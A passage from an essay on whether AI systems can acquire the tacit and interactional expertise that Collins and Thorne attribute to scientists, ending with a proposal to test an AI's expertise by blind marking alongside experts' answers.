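Some judgements that Collins calls tacit may also be easier to write down than he suggests. An AI system can look up an author's record, or measure how often a journal's authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody knows how much mutual citation is too much, and joke that their own paper might fail because it cites Collins so often. But a model can learn from many examples without a fixed limit. It can also read Collins's account of why physicists ignored Weber's 1996 paper. Each time a sociologist explains a judgement like that, some of it stops being tacit, although scientists keep forming new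 tacit judgements.

Collins and Thorne concede that their arguments cannot rule out future developments, and that a model able to follow speech could in principle learn from experts' conversation if someone controlled which conversations it heard. The barrier is then largely one of access, which laboratories could remove by letting an AI system listen to their meetings. Collins and Thorne also see no reason why machines should not do valuable research in fields where scientists already agree on their procedures, such as molecular biology. Much robot-run science is of this kind, so their objection applies mainly to new effects and disputed results.

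Scientists could test an AI system for interactional expertise the way they tested Collins. Experimenters would mark its answers alongside their colleagues', without knowing whose were whose. The test could also include recordings of real runs, some with faults the experimenters had already identified. For a technique like Ana's, they would have to run the test before she retired, while somebody could still mark the answers.
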